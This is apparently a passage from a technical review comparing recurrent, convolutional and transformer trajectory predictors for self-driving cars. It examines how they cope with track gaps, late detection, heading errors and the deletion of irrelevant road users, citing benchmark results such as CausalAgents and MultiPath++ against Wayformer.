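The field moved from images of the road to vectors and then to transformers (Zhou et al.). The image-based models lost detail when they rounded positions to pixels, and they needed a lot of computation. VectorNet replaced the image with polylines in 2020, and LaneGCN added the connections between lanes. Transformers then adopted this vector format. Comparing MotionCNN with Wayformer therefore tests the input format, pixels or polylines, as much as it tests convolution against attention. LaneGCN and MultiPath++ are better reference points because they use vector maps.

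Datasets grew at the same time. Researchers developed Social LSTM on the small pedestrian recordings. TrajNet, which Giuliari and colleagues called the largest benchmark of its kind in 2020, contained 11,448 tracks, and the Waymo data released in 2021 have roughly a hundred times as many examples. Franco and colleagues remark that transformers are hard to train on small datasets because they build in few assumptions about the data's structure, which fits BERT's poor result on TrajNet. Some of the rise in transformers' scores comes from data that the earlier recurrent and convolutional models never had. Only retraining those models on the same data would show whether they would have gained as much.

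Early LSTMs predicted one future, MultiPath chose among fixed anchors, and transformers mostly use learned queries to produce several futures. MultiPath++ shows that learned modes do not require an attention-based encoder. Many models now apply the training loss only to the predicted path closest to the recorded one, much as minFDE counts only the closest prediction.

The way the input is represented can affect accuracy more than the choice of network. Franco and colleagues tested a version of BERT, a transformer, that predicts all future steps at once by choosing among 1,000 options. They gave the same model either the person's movement since the last step or the person's position relative to the start of the track. The average error was 0.59 m with movements and 0.77 m with positions, a difference of 0.18 m, while the retrained LSTM and transformer differed by 0.02 m. Driving models involve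 a similar choice between an agent-centric and a shared frame, and Scene Transformer differs from Wayformer and MultiPath++ in this respect.

The models also differ in size, training data and ensembling, and these differences do not all favour the same family. Roelofs and colleagues removed ensembles and trained all their models on the same data, but the models still differed in size and coordinate frame. Navarro and colleagues fixed the data and the splits, but tested only transformers. The pedestrian study by Franco and colleagues comes closest to changing only the sequence model, but it covers only people on foot, without neighbours or a map. For driving data, comparing MultiPath++ with Wayformer isolates the effect of attention best. Both came from Waymo and use polylines, an agent-centric frame and learned modes, but MultiPath++ encodes tracks with LSTMs and Wayformer uses attention.

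## How past motion is encoded, and what gaps and wrong headings do

MultiPath++ and Wayformer are almost equally accurate on Waymo's clean tracks. Tracks in a moving car are less clean, because the perception software may lose a car behind a lorry for a few frames, detect a cyclist only a moment before the planner needs a forecast, or wrongly report that a van is facing sideways. How much these problems degrade a forecast depends on how the network encodes past motion and on the coordinates in which it receives the rest of the scene.

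### Running memory, stacked images and time stamps

An LSTM reads one state $x_t$ at a time. It computes three gates from the new state and its previous output $h_{t-1}$: one for keeping old memory ($f_t$), one for writing new content ($i_t$) and one for output ($o_t$). Each has the form $\sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$ with its own learned weights, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The memory $c_t$ then changes as follows:

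$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c), \qquad c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. If the keep gate is near 1 and the write gate near 0, the old memory passes through a step almost unchanged. The order of the states is the only indication of time, unless the designer adds something to the state itself. In the benchmark by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, the LSTM's input includes a validity flag, which is 0 for frames in which the tracker lost the agent. MultiPath++ also receives the flag, along with the changes in position, heading, speed and flag since the previous step.

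MotionCNN encodes an agent's past motion as a stack of image channels, with one position in each, and has no running memory. The network must infer speed from the distance between the marks in successive channels, because speed is not given as a number. If a frame has no observation, its channel is blank and the other marks stay in their own channels.

Attention has no built-in order at all, so a transformer needs explicit time stamps. Giuliari and colleagues add a vector $p^t$ to the features of each time step $t$. Its entries are waves of different lengths:

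$$p_{t,d} = \sin\!\big(t/10000^{d/D}\big) \text{ for even } d, \qquad p_{t,d} = \cos\!\big(t/10000^{d/D}\big) \text{ for odd } d$$

Here $D$ is the length of the vector and $d$ counts its entries. Each time step has a different combination of values. A mask leaves out a missing frame by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. *MissFormer* (2021) describes putting a special code in the empty slot instead, so that the transformer can learn that the code means "missing".

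### A gap in the middle of a track

Take a car that moves 2 m per step in a straight line. Measured from its present position, its last four positions are −6, −4, −2 and 0 m, and the tracker misses the third. To keep the arithmetic short, give the LSTM one memory number that stores recent movement, fix its keep and write gates at 0.5 and leave out the tanh. Each update then takes the average of the old memory and the latest movement. With the complete track, the memory goes from 0 to 1.0, 1.5 and 1.75, on its way to the true value of 2. With the gap, the result depends on what the software does with the empty frame:

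| Treatment of the third frame | Positions the LSTM receives (m) | Movements (m) | Final memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | −6, −4, −2, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.75 |
| Delete the frame and close up the rest | −6, −4, 0 | 2, 4 | 2.50 |
| Fill the frame with a zero | −6, −4, 0, 0 | 2, 4, 0 | 1.25 |
| Skip the update and divide the next movement by two steps | −6, −4, –, 0 | 2, –, 2 | 1.50 |

Closing up the gap makes the car seem faster than it was. Filling it with a zero makes the car appear to jump forward 4 m and stop, because zero is the car's present position in these coordinates. A trained LSTM with a validity flag can learn to handle the zero, but only if its input also shows that the next movement took two steps. This error in speed disappears if the data include a velocity for each frame, as Waymo's do.

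A transformer can process the same track using attention, with a query from the present step. If the scores of the four steps, from oldest to newest, are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the softmax gives them weights of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Masking the third step removes its 0.24 and leaves 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84 for the others, so most of the lost weight goes to the present. The three remaining positions keep their time stamps, −3, −2 and 0, so the input still shows that the car covered 4 m in two steps. If the software renumbers them −2, −1 and 0, the transformer receives the same false speed as the LSTM in the second row. If it writes a zero and omits the mask, the car again appears to jump and stop. A transformer handles a gap well when it has both the mask and the original time stamps, and an LSTM needs equivalent information in its input.

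When Giuliari and colleagues deleted some of the eight frames that their transformer normally receives on the pedestrian benchmark TrajNet, the age of the newest observation mattered far more than the number of observations. Deleting six frames but keeping the current one left two positions, 2.8 seconds apart, and raised the average error from 0.356 m to 0.406 m, or 14%. Deleting six frames including the current one raised the error to 0.669 m, 88% above the error with all eight frames. (The paper's text gives 16% and 91%, which don't match its own table.) In the second case the newest position was 2.4 seconds old, so the transformer in effect had to predict 7.2 seconds ahead instead of 4.8. Deleting only the current frame raised the error by 9%.

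They conclude that transformers are superior here because recurrent networks "cannot work with missing data". But they ran no LSTM in this test, and the claim is too strong. An LSTM can handle gaps if its input includes a validity flag. They also found that filling the gaps by linear interpolation gave slightly better results than leaving out the missing points, and an LSTM can read an interpolated track as easily as a transformer can.

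### Late detection

Interpolation can fill a gap in a track because there are observations on both sides, but an agent that has only just come into view has no earlier observations to interpolate from. This also happens in recorded data. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022), an earlier paper by Muñoz Sánchez and others, tags Waymo tracks as late if they begin 0.3 seconds or less before the prediction, and as very late if they begin 0.1 seconds before it.

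In their later benchmark, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues created the extreme case artificially. They compared a constant-velocity baseline, the LSTM, MotionCNN and MultiPath++ on a third of Waymo's validation data, which gave them 54,903 vehicles, 6,958 pedestrians and 1,784 cyclists to predict. Two of their three faults concern the track: a single observation, and a last heading wrong by 90 degrees. They tested each model first as originally trained. Then they trained a new version for each fault, on the original data plus a copy containing the fault, and tested it on the same fault. The errors below are minADE in metres over eight seconds, with the rise over the model's ordinary error in brackets:

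| Model | Ordinary tracks | One observation | One observation, after retraining | Heading wrong by 90° | Heading wrong by 90°, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | – | 8.83 | – |
| LSTM | 5.16 | 9.44 (+83%) | 9.37 | 23.45 (+354%) | 6.30 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 3.96 (+185%) | 1.75 | 18.74 (+1248%) | 1.46 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.49 (+86%) | 2.40 | 20.70 (+1445%) | 1.31 |

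The LSTM predicts only one path, so the gap between 5.16 m and 1.34 m is not all due to better modelling.

With a single observation, the error of the LSTM and of MultiPath++ rose by about 85%, and that of MotionCNN by 184.89%. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues attribute the difference to the input, since a single mark in a picture does not show speed, whereas the other two models receive velocity or speed as a number. That explanation fits these results but fits less well after retraining. The error of MotionCNN, the convolutional model, then fell sharply to 1.75 m, while the two models with recurrent encoders barely improved. MultiPath++ stayed at 2.40 m even though it still received the speed. The researchers give no reason for this, and three models are too few to attribute it to recurrence.

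MultiPath++ also shows how relative degradation can mislead. Retraining lowered its error on single observations from 2.49 m to 2.40 m and its error on ordinary tracks from 1.34 m to 1.28 m. Relative degradation still rose from 85.82% to 87.50%, because the error on ordinary tracks fell by a slightly larger proportion.

With one observation, the LSTM did worse than the constant-velocity baseline, 9.44 m against 8.83 m, and remained worse after retraining, even though its input included the velocity that the baseline uses. A transformer trained on very short histories has the same problem. *How many Observations are Enough?* (Monti, Porrello and colleagues, 2022) used a transformer that attends over time and then over the people in the scene. On the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings, its average error for a single guess was 0.43 m with the usual eight observations. When it was trained from scratch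 on two observations, its error was 0.57 m, against 0.53 m for constant velocity. The transformer also did worse than constant velocity on the paper's drone footage and on driving data from Lyft.

Monti and colleagues then trained the two-observation transformer to imitate the internal features of the eight-observation one, a technique called distillation, and the error dropped to 0.46 m. The transformer still received only two observations at test time, so the earlier failure came largely from how it had been trained.

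### Transformers with shorter histories than in training

The benchmark by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues includes no transformers. Other researchers have shortened the histories given to transformers, but to several observations rather than one, and on other datasets. In the table below, minADE is in metres, "as trained" means the model was trained on full histories, and "retrained" means a separate copy was trained on the short length. The results for AgentFormer come from *Adapting to Length Shift* (Xu and Fu, 2024), and those for HiVT, an earlier transformer for vector maps, come from *TaPD* (2026). The results for QCNet and DeMo, which combines attention with recurrent Mamba layers, come from *Recover to Predict* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

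| Model | Dataset | Short history | Error, full history | Error, short history, as trained | Error, short history, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | nuScenes | 2 of 4 steps | 1.86 | 2.26 (+22%) | 2.02 (+9%) |
| HiVT | Argoverse 1 | 5 of 20 steps | 0.702 | 0.943 (+34%) | 0.781 (+11%) |
| QCNet | Argoverse 1 | 5 of 20 steps | 0.709 | 0.807 (+14%) | 0.747 (+5%) |
| DeMo | Argoverse 1 | 5 of 20 steps | 0.606 | 0.781 (+29%) | 0.669 (+10%) |
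| QCNet | Argoverse 2 | 10 of 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.900 (+24%) | 0.741 (+2%) |
| DeMo | Argoverse 2 | 10 of 50 steps | 0.658 | 0.861 (+31%) | 0.675 (+3%) |

Xu and Fu also report figures for HiVT with histories of 10, 20 and 30 steps on Argoverse 1, but that dataset provides only 20, so it is unclear what the figures measure.

Comparing the last two columns separates two effects of a shorter history. It contains less information, which retraining can't restore, and it differs from the input the network was trained on, which retraining corrects. On Argoverse 2, with one second of history instead of five, retraining removed about nine-tenths of the extra error for both models. Zhou and colleagues call the gain from retraining modest, but in their results the retrained models' error was only 2 or 3% higher than with the full five seconds.

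Xu and Fu traced AgentFormer's trouble with changes in history length to its time stamps and its layer normalisation. AgentFormer numbers the steps from the start of the history, so the present is step 4 when four steps are observed but step 2 when only two are. In training, the number 2 belonged to a state one second before the present. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's features, divides by their spread, and then applies a scale and an offset learned in training. Xu and Fu trained copies of AgentFormer on pedestrian histories of two, six and eight steps and found clearly different means and spreads, so a scale learned for one length does not suit another.

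Xu and Fu's remedy gives each history length its own time stamps and normalisation, and shares all other weights. It reduced the error at two steps on nuScenes to 1.92 m. The error rose to 2.13 m with shared time stamps and to 2.12 m with shared normalisation. It rose further, to 2.23 m, without a third component, which trains the short-history predictions to match the long-history ones. The two causes they name are therefore real, but they don't explain the whole problem. Nor is the problem limited to one badly trained copy, because Xu and Fu state in their *Supplementary Material for Adapting to Length Shift* (2024) that they tested the pre-trained models that accompany the official code.

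An LSTM has no time stamps that could be wrong, but its memory depends on how many updates it has had. In the toy example, the car moved at 2 m per step throughout, yet the memory was 1.0 after one movement and 1.75 after three. Layers trained to read the memory after three movements would treat 1.0 as a sign of a slower car. So there is good reason to expect a length problem in recurrent predictors too. Xu and Fu say that such methods also have limitations here, but they tested only transformers. Qiu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Observation Length of Trajectory Prediction via Contrastive Learning*, argue that current architectures are already sophisticated enough to handle a change in observation length without extra components. The retraining results support this.

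Zhou and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison between recurrence and attention. They add a chain of small modules to an existing predictor, and each module uses the features of a short history to estimate the features of a slightly longer one. During training only, another module reconstructs the missing positions, which forces the estimated features to be useful. They tested three versions of this reconstruction module and kept everything else the same. With ten observed steps on Argoverse 2, the average error of the whole predictor was 0.662 m with a GRU (a simplified LSTM), 0.653 m with attention and 0.652 m with Mamba. Cutting the history from fifty steps to ten raised the error by about 3% in all three versions. The choice of architecture made hardly any difference, but the comparison covers only a module that does not run when the predictor is in use.

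Training on many history lengths helped. With the full method, which also cuts several training examples from each recording, QCNet had an error of 0.727 m with one second of history, the same as the original QCNet with five seconds. DeMo had an error of 0.617 m with one second, better than the original DeMo's 0.658 m with five. Some newer predictors include this kind of training from the start. *SHARP* (2026), for instance, describes a model that takes short input windows and trains on varying lengths.

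The two tables together don't show that transformers tolerate late detection better, despite a rise of 14 to 34% against 83% or more. Five or ten observations still show how an agent is speeding up or turning, which a single observation can't. The datasets and horizons also differ.

### A wrong heading in the agent-centric frame

In the benchmark by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, wrong headings caused the largest errors. When the agent's last heading was off by 90 degrees, MultiPath++'s error rose 1444.78% to 20.70 m. All three learned models did far worse than a constant-velocity model.

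The cause is the agent-centric frame, in which the software rotates the whole scene by this one measured heading. If the heading is wrong by an angle $\theta$, every lane and every neighbour ends up in the wrong place. A point at distance $r$ and its misplaced copy form a triangle with the origin. Two sides have length $r$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, so the distance between the two points is

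$$2r\sin(\theta/2)$$

A heading error of 5 degrees moves a point 50 m away by $100 \times \sin 2.5^\circ \approx 4.4$ m, more than the width of a typical lane. An error of 90 degrees moves it by $100 \times \sin 45^\circ \approx 71$ m. An error in the agent's position, however, shifts near and far points by the same amount.

The rotation preserves the scene's internal geometry, so the car is still in its lane and its past track still points along that lane. But the car no longer faces along the fixed axis that agents faced in every training example. A network that has learned to send cars forward along that axis still does so, and the software then rotates the prediction back by the wrong angle. Suppose a car drives straight on at 5 m/s and the network predicts the right speed at a right angle to the true direction. After eight seconds the two paths are 57 m apart, and the average distance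 over the whole horizon is about 29 m. The benchmark errors of 19 to 23 m are similar in size, given that its agents include slow cars and pedestrians.

In metres, the error grew by a similar amount for all three models, although the percentages were very different. It rose by 18.29 m for the recurrent LSTM, 17.35 m for the convolutional MotionCNN and 19.36 m for the hybrid MultiPath++. The increases were similar because all three models received the scene in the same frame.

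Constant velocity was unaffected because it does not use the heading. A tracker that gets the velocity wrong would harm it directly.

Retraining removed most of the error caused by the faulty heading. MotionCNN's error with the faulty heading was 1.46 m, and MultiPath++ reached 1.31 m, slightly better than its 1.33 m with the correct one. The LSTM's was 6.30 m. On ordinary tracks, retraining made the LSTM and MotionCNN about 4% less accurate and did not reduce MultiPath++'s accuracy. So the input contained enough information to recover the true direction, probably from the past positions. The test is easy after retraining, though, because the fault was always exactly 90 degrees in both training and testing, so a network only had to distinguish two cases. It is an open question whether the same network would cope with 20 or 180 degrees, and Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues leave the effect of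 severity to future work.

Smaller heading errors are probably more common, especially for slow agents. When a predictor infers heading from motion, as on Argoverse 1, small position errors are enough to cause them. At ten samples per second, a car moving at 10 m/s covers 1 m between samples, and a sideways error of 10 cm in one position turns the estimated heading by about 6 degrees. At 1 m/s the car covers only 10 cm, and the same error turns the heading by 45 degrees. Using more than two positions reduces the error, but the estimate then reacts later to a real turn.

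### Other frames of reference

Wayformer and MTR also use the agent-centric frame, and attention does not prevent the rotation because the wrong angle is already in their input. The choice of frame is separate from the choice of network type. Two other frames should limit how far the error spreads, but this argument rests on geometry because the benchmark tested neither.

A scene-wide coordinate frame, as in Scene Transformer, does not depend on the predicted agent's heading. If the frame follows the recording car, its orientation comes from that car's own positioning system. A wrong heading for one van then changes one number in that van's state but not the coordinates of the lanes and neighbours. However, the network needs more training examples, because turns appear in different orientations in its input.

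In QCNet's pairwise-relative encoding, a wrong heading in an agent's latest state alters the relations between that state and everything else. It does not alter the relations among other cars, between other cars and lanes, or between the agent's earlier states and the road. On Argoverse 2, that leaves 49 of the agent's 50 observed states correct. However, if the network outputs the future path in a frame set by the agent's latest heading, the heading error rotates the whole path. An error of 5 degrees then moves a point 50 m along the path by 4.4 m.

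### Noise from real tracking

Real trackers produce all these faults at once, in smaller amounts, together with jitter and mixed-up identities. Monti and colleagues compared forecasts from human-corrected tracks with forecasts from the output of tracking software, using drone footage of a university campus. Their transformer with eight observations lost accuracy in every one of the five scenes below, by anything from 5% to 116%. The figures are average errors for a single guess:

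| Scene | Transformer, 8 observations, corrected tracks | Transformer, 8 observations, tracker output | Transformer, 2 observations, tracker output | Constant velocity, tracker output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bookstore | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| nexus | 0.64 | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.38 |
| deathCircle | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| gates | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| hyang | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

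On tracker output, the eight-observation transformer lost to the two-observation transformer in four of the five scenes, and in the same four it did no better than a constant-velocity model. A longer history helps only if it is correct, and each extra frame gives the tracker another chance to confuse two people or lose one. The longer history still helped in hyang, where tracking errors did little harm. The comparison includes no recurrent or convolutional network, so it doesn't show whether those would have lost more or less accuracy.

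One test compares the families directly. *MacFormer* (2023) tests its own predictor, which links each agent's motion to the lanes around it, against LaneGCN and MultiPath++ on Argoverse 1. It reports that MacFormer degraded least as the developers masked more frames of the motion histories or added stronger random noise to them. This is weak evidence for attention, because the developers were testing their own model and show the result only as curves, without numbers. MacFormer also mixes all three families. It uses attention to combine agents and map, but it encodes motion over time with one-dimensional convolutions followed by an LSTM, and produces its output with another LSTM.

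The comparison models were also small versions. The MultiPath++ had 1.6 million parameters, while the one that Roelofs and colleagues retrained had 125 million. The small MultiPath++ had an endpoint error of 1.36 m, compared with 1.17 m for the small LaneGCN. On the Argoverse 1 leaderboard the order is reversed, with 1.21 m for a MultiPath++ ensemble and 1.36 m for LaneGCN. The developers also trained a small Scene Transformer but left it out of the noise test. Random noise is also a mild fault compared with a small change chosen to do as much harm as possible.

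## How other road users are modelled, and sensitivity to irrelevant ones

After encoding the tracks, a predictor has one vector per agent and must combine these vectors into a forecast for the target. The number of agents ranges from a handful to over a hundred, and most of them don't affect what the target does next. Roelofs and colleagues report that people who watched Waymo's recordings judged that, on average, only 13% of the agents influenced the recording car. Ideally, the forecast would depend only on the agents that affect the target, so removing the others would not change it.

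### Four ways to combine neighbours

Social LSTM's pooling layer computes one sum of memory vectors $h_j$ for each cell $c$ of the grid around person $i$:

$$H_i(c) = \sum_{j \in c} h_j$$

People outside the grid have no influence, and the network cannot tell apart two people in the same cell. Trajectron++, which is also recurrent, instead merges all neighbouring pedestrians into one node and all vehicles into another, so a pedestrian in front of the target and one behind it enter the network as a single item (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, *You Mostly Walk Alone*, 2021).

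MotionCNN takes only an image as input, so two cars affect each other's features only where a filter's window covers both. For distant cars, this happens only in the deeper layers. The image channels also don't record which marks at successive time steps belong to the same road user.

A graph network computes a message for every pair of agents and adds the messages up:

$$s_i' = \gamma\Big(s_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(s_i, s_j)\Big)$$

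Here $s_i$ is the vector of agent $i$, and $\phi$ and $\gamma$ are small learned networks. Because $\phi$ takes both agents as input, the message from a lorry to the car behind it can differ from its message to a car in the next lane.

Attention follows the same scheme with one restriction, that the softmax weights $\alpha_{ij}$ on the messages $v_j$ sum to one:

$$s_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

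Transformers differ in which elements share a softmax. Scene Transformer uses factorised attention, with separate layers for time and for agents, and compares far fewer pairs than Wayformer's early fusion. With 32 agents and 11 observed steps, early fusion has 352 agent states and compares $352^2 = 123{,}904$ pairs, while the factorised layers compare $32 \times 11^2 + 11 \times 32^2 = 15{,}136$. Early fusion lets a car's present state draw directly on another car's position half a second ago, whereas factorised attention needs two layers to do this. But because agents and lanes share a softmax in early fusion, deleting an agent raises the weights on the lanes. Scene Transformer attends to the road in separate layers, so its road weights don't depend directly on how many agents are present.

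### Deleting a parked car

Suppose the target follows a braking car, with two parked cars at the kerb. Let each neighbour's message be a single number, the speed in m/s that the target should lose: 4 from the braking car and 0 from each parked car. The attention scores are 2 for the braking car and 1 for each parked one, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The combined message then depends on who is present:

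| Neighbours present | Sum | Average | Largest value | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car and two parked cars | 4.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Braking car and one parked car | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Braking car alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The parked cars contribute nothing to the attention result, yet removing them raises it by more than two-thirds, because their share of the weight moves to the braking car. Training can reduce this effect by giving parked cars low scores. With a score of −3 each, the two parked cars together take about 1% of the weight, and the result is 3.95. But these small shares add up in a crowded street, where forty parked cars with that score take 21% of the weight and the result falls to 3.15.

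Summing the messages causes a different problem. If the learned message from a parked car is 0.1 instead of exactly 0, forty parked cars add another 4.0 and double the slowdown. Taking the largest value avoids both problems, but the result jumps if the deleted agent supplied that value. Measurements on real scenes suggest that MultiPath++ is less steady than a transformer when irrelevant agents are removed, even though its gating step keeps the largest values, which on this arithmetic alone should make it steadier.

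### The CausalAgents test

Roelofs and colleagues collected causal-agent labels for the 20-second recordings from which Waymo cuts its validation scenes. The five annotators used a three-dimensional viewer with camera images and were told to include an agent when in doubt. An agent was labelled causal if at least one annotator chose it. Most causal agents were chosen by all five, but 24% were chosen by only one. Causal agents were on average 28.4 m from the recording car, compared with 49.4 m for all agents, and cyclists were more often causal than cars or pedestrians.

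The researchers deleted an agent by setting its validity flag to false at every time step, and they checked that each model's code then ignored it. They made four altered versions of the data. The first left out all non-causal agents. The second left out randomly chosen non-causal agents, as many as the scene had causal ones. The third left out every agent that had moved less than 10 cm, whether causal or not, and the fourth left out all causal agents. Because the labels apply only to the recording car, the models were scored only on their predictions for that car.

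The next table gives per-example sensitivity as a percentage of the model's ordinary minADE. Each model was trained either on the recording car alone or on all agents.

| Model | Trained on | Ordinary minADE (m) | All non-causal deleted | Equal number of non-causal deleted | Stationary deleted | All causal deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ (125 million parameters) | recording car | 0.376 | 37.5% | 16.4% | 25.0% | 40.6% |
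| Wayformer (42 million) | recording car | 0.393 | 25.7% | 10.6% | 13.9% | 31.1% |
| Scene Transformer (15 million) | recording car | 0.250 | 26.8% | 9.3% | 17.3% | 27.1% |
| MultiPath++ | all agents | 0.900 | 25.1% | 11.5% | 17.9% | 25.7% |
| Scene Transformer, marginal | all agents | 0.305 | 26.6% | 8.2% | 20.8% | 29.7% |
| Scene Transformer, joint | all agents | 0.493 | 34.5% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 42.0% |

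The first three rows are the usual evidence that transformers are less sensitive to irrelevant traffic. The average change in error follows a similar order, at 0.067 m for Scene Transformer, 0.101 m for Wayformer and 0.141 m for MultiPath++. The error changed by 0.1 m or less in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a long tail of scenes, and by as much as 8 m in some. If a forecast depends on an irrelevant car, an attacker who controls that car's track can alter the forecast.

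All the models responded more to causal agents than to non-causal ones when equal numbers of each were deleted. The average change in the forecasts across the six versions was 0.145 m for causal agents and 0.051 m for non-causal ones. Deleting every non-causal agent changed the forecasts almost as much as deleting every causal one, but there are roughly seven times as many non-causal agents.

The change for causal agents divided by the change for an equal number of non-causal ones measures selectivity independently of the model's ordinary error. This ratio is 2.5 for MultiPath++ trained on the recording car and 2.2 for the version trained on all agents. Among the transformers, it is 2.9 for Wayformer and between 3.0 and 4.1 for the three versions of Scene Transformer. Every transformer version tested was more selective than both versions of MultiPath++, which is better evidence for transformers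 than the headline percentages, but the comparison covers only three designs, which differ in more than attention.

### Why the test does not rank the families

The ranking in percentages depends on how each model was trained. MultiPath++ moves from most to least sensitive when trained on all agents, because its ordinary error grows faster than the change in metres. Training Scene Transformer to make joint predictions raised its sensitivity from 26.6% to 34.5%, or from 0.081 m to 0.170 m. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that modelling the agents jointly makes a network rely more on non-causal ones, but their data only partly support this. The joint version reacted more strongly to every deletion, but it had the highest selectivity of the six, and its average error rose by only 2% when the non-causal agents were removed, compared with 8% for the marginal version. A joint model's six futures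 have to cover combinations of all agents' actions, so removing some agents may only change which of the recording car's options are included in the six.

The models also differ in size and coordinate frame. Among the three trained on the recording car, the largest is the most sensitive and the two smaller ones are about equally sensitive. Scene Transformer, which uses a global frame, reacted more to the deletion of distant agents than Wayformer, which uses an agent-centric frame. The researchers suspect that large coordinate values are the cause. Scene Transformer's error with no agents deleted was also 36% lower than Wayformer's here, although Wayformer does better on the Waymo leaderboard, so the training set-up evidently favoured one of them.

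The order changes again when the same study measures the smallest distance between any path predicted before the deletion and any path predicted after it. For the models trained on the recording car, this distance was 0.014 m for Wayformer, 0.037 m for MultiPath++ and 0.103 m for Scene Transformer, which puts the recurrent model, MultiPath++, between the two transformers. The measure is lenient, because one path that barely changes is enough for a low value. Wayformer's forecasts also changed least when the causal agents were removed (0.016 m), so it may respond less to other agents in general.

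Later tests with the same labels show how much one transformer's measured sensitivity can vary between set-ups. Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, measured a sensitivity of 21.5% for an MTR trained only on the recording car and 19.5% for one trained on more targets with a fifth of the data. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, also used a fifth of the data, trained MTR five times and found 12.7%, give or take 1.7 points between runs. The highest and lowest MTR results differ by almost nine points, not much less than the 12 points between MultiPath++ and Wayformer.

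None of these tests includes a predictor that processes images, so the sensitivity of convolutional predictors to irrelevant agents has not been measured on these labels. None of the studies swapped only the module that combines agents. Navarro and colleagues have since built a training and test split on the labels, but all the trained models they compare on it are transformers.

### Four explanations

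The explanations that Roelofs and colleagues offer for this sensitivity have little to do with attention, and two of them rest on MultiPath++ itself.

Overfitting is the explanation with the most direct support. One MultiPath++ model was trained for a million steps, although its validation error was lowest after 210,000. In one scene, the model from step 210,000 behaved sensibly, but the fully trained one predicted that the car would slow down once the other traffic was gone. Spurious cues, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, can help a network memorise training scenes and then mislead it when they are missing.

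Another possible cause is that the altered scenes are unlike anything in the training data, where streets with almost no agents are rare. All the models reacted more as the share of deleted agents grew, but the softmax arithmetic would produce the same pattern, so this result cannot separate the two causes. However, MultiPath++ also shows the pattern, and it doesn't combine agents with a softmax.

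The models may also infer the shape of the road from the vehicles on it, such as a row of parked cars that marks the kerb, even though the map is in the input. After the deletions, some of the paths MultiPath++ predicted turned right in the middle of a straight road.

The last explanation is that models that learn their modes from data are not guaranteed to cover every manoeuvre, and deleting road users can change which ones they predict. In one scene, Scene Transformer no longer predicted the right turn that the driver made after a deletion. The researchers found this example and the one with the parked cars by looking through the scenes with the largest changes, so the examples show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

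### Dropping agents in training, and more data

If unfamiliar, emptier scenes are part of the problem, training on such scenes should help. Roelofs and colleagues tested this on MultiPath++ by dropping each eligible agent from a training scene with probability 0.1. Dropping only stationary agents, which needs no human labels, lowered the ordinary error from 0.900 m to 0.819 m and the per-example change from 0.226 m to 0.183 m. Dropping any agent for which the benchmark requires no prediction lowered the change only to 0.209 m and raised the ordinary error to 0.948 m. The two methods look equally good when the change is given as a percentage of ordinary error (22.3% and 22.0%), but only because the second model's ordinary error is larger.

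Using the human labels reduced sensitivity only slightly. The researchers moved about 30,000 labelled scenes into the training data and dropped only non-causal agents. The change was 0.138 m, compared with 0.150 m for a model trained on the same scenes without dropping, and relative sensitivity was 37.0% compared with 38.0%.

More data had a larger effect. MultiPath++ had a sensitivity of 37.0% when trained on a tenth of the training set, 28.0% on half and 25.1% on all of it. This 12-point drop is as large as the gap between MultiPath++ and Wayformer in the main comparison, so a study that gives one family more data than another could produce a gap of that size from the difference in data alone.

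### Gating attention by relevance

Ahmadi and colleagues changed the network instead of the data. Their model, CRiTIC, adds a module to MTR that estimates which agents influence which. A GRU encodes each track, and one round of message passing on a graph of all agents produces a gate between 0 and 1 for every ordered pair. The module learns without human labels. One loss term pushes the share of open gates towards a small preset value. The module also learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the encoded tracks from the agents whose gates are open. The idea comes from Granger causality, in which series A causes series B if A's past improves predictions of B beyond what B's own past allows.

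The gates then multiply the attention weights. Writing $\Phi$ for the softmax weights, $A$ for the gates and $N$ for random noise, the layer computes

$$(\Phi \odot A)V + \alpha\,\big(\Phi \odot (1-A)\big)N$$

with $\alpha$ set to zero after training. The gates come after the softmax, and this matters. In the example with the parked cars, closing their gates removes their messages, which were zero anyway, but leaves the braking car with a weight of 0.58. If the parked cars then disappear from the input, that weight still jumps to 1. The formula suggests that the protection comes from the noise. During training, a closed agent injects noise in proportion to its attention weight, so the network lowers its error by giving that agent a low score, and an agent with a low score leaves little weight to redistribute when it is deleted. This would explain a result that Ahmadi and colleagues report: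 CRiTIC was still less sensitive than the baselines when they opened all the gates at test time. They too attribute this to the attention weights having adapted to the gates.

The robustness results, all for models trained only on the recording car, show a price:

| Model | Ordinary minADE (m) | minADE after deletion (m) | Per-example sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 | 0.360 | 21.5% |
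| CRiTIC, 20% of links open | 0.362 | 0.380 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links open | 0.389 | 0.399 | 9.9% |

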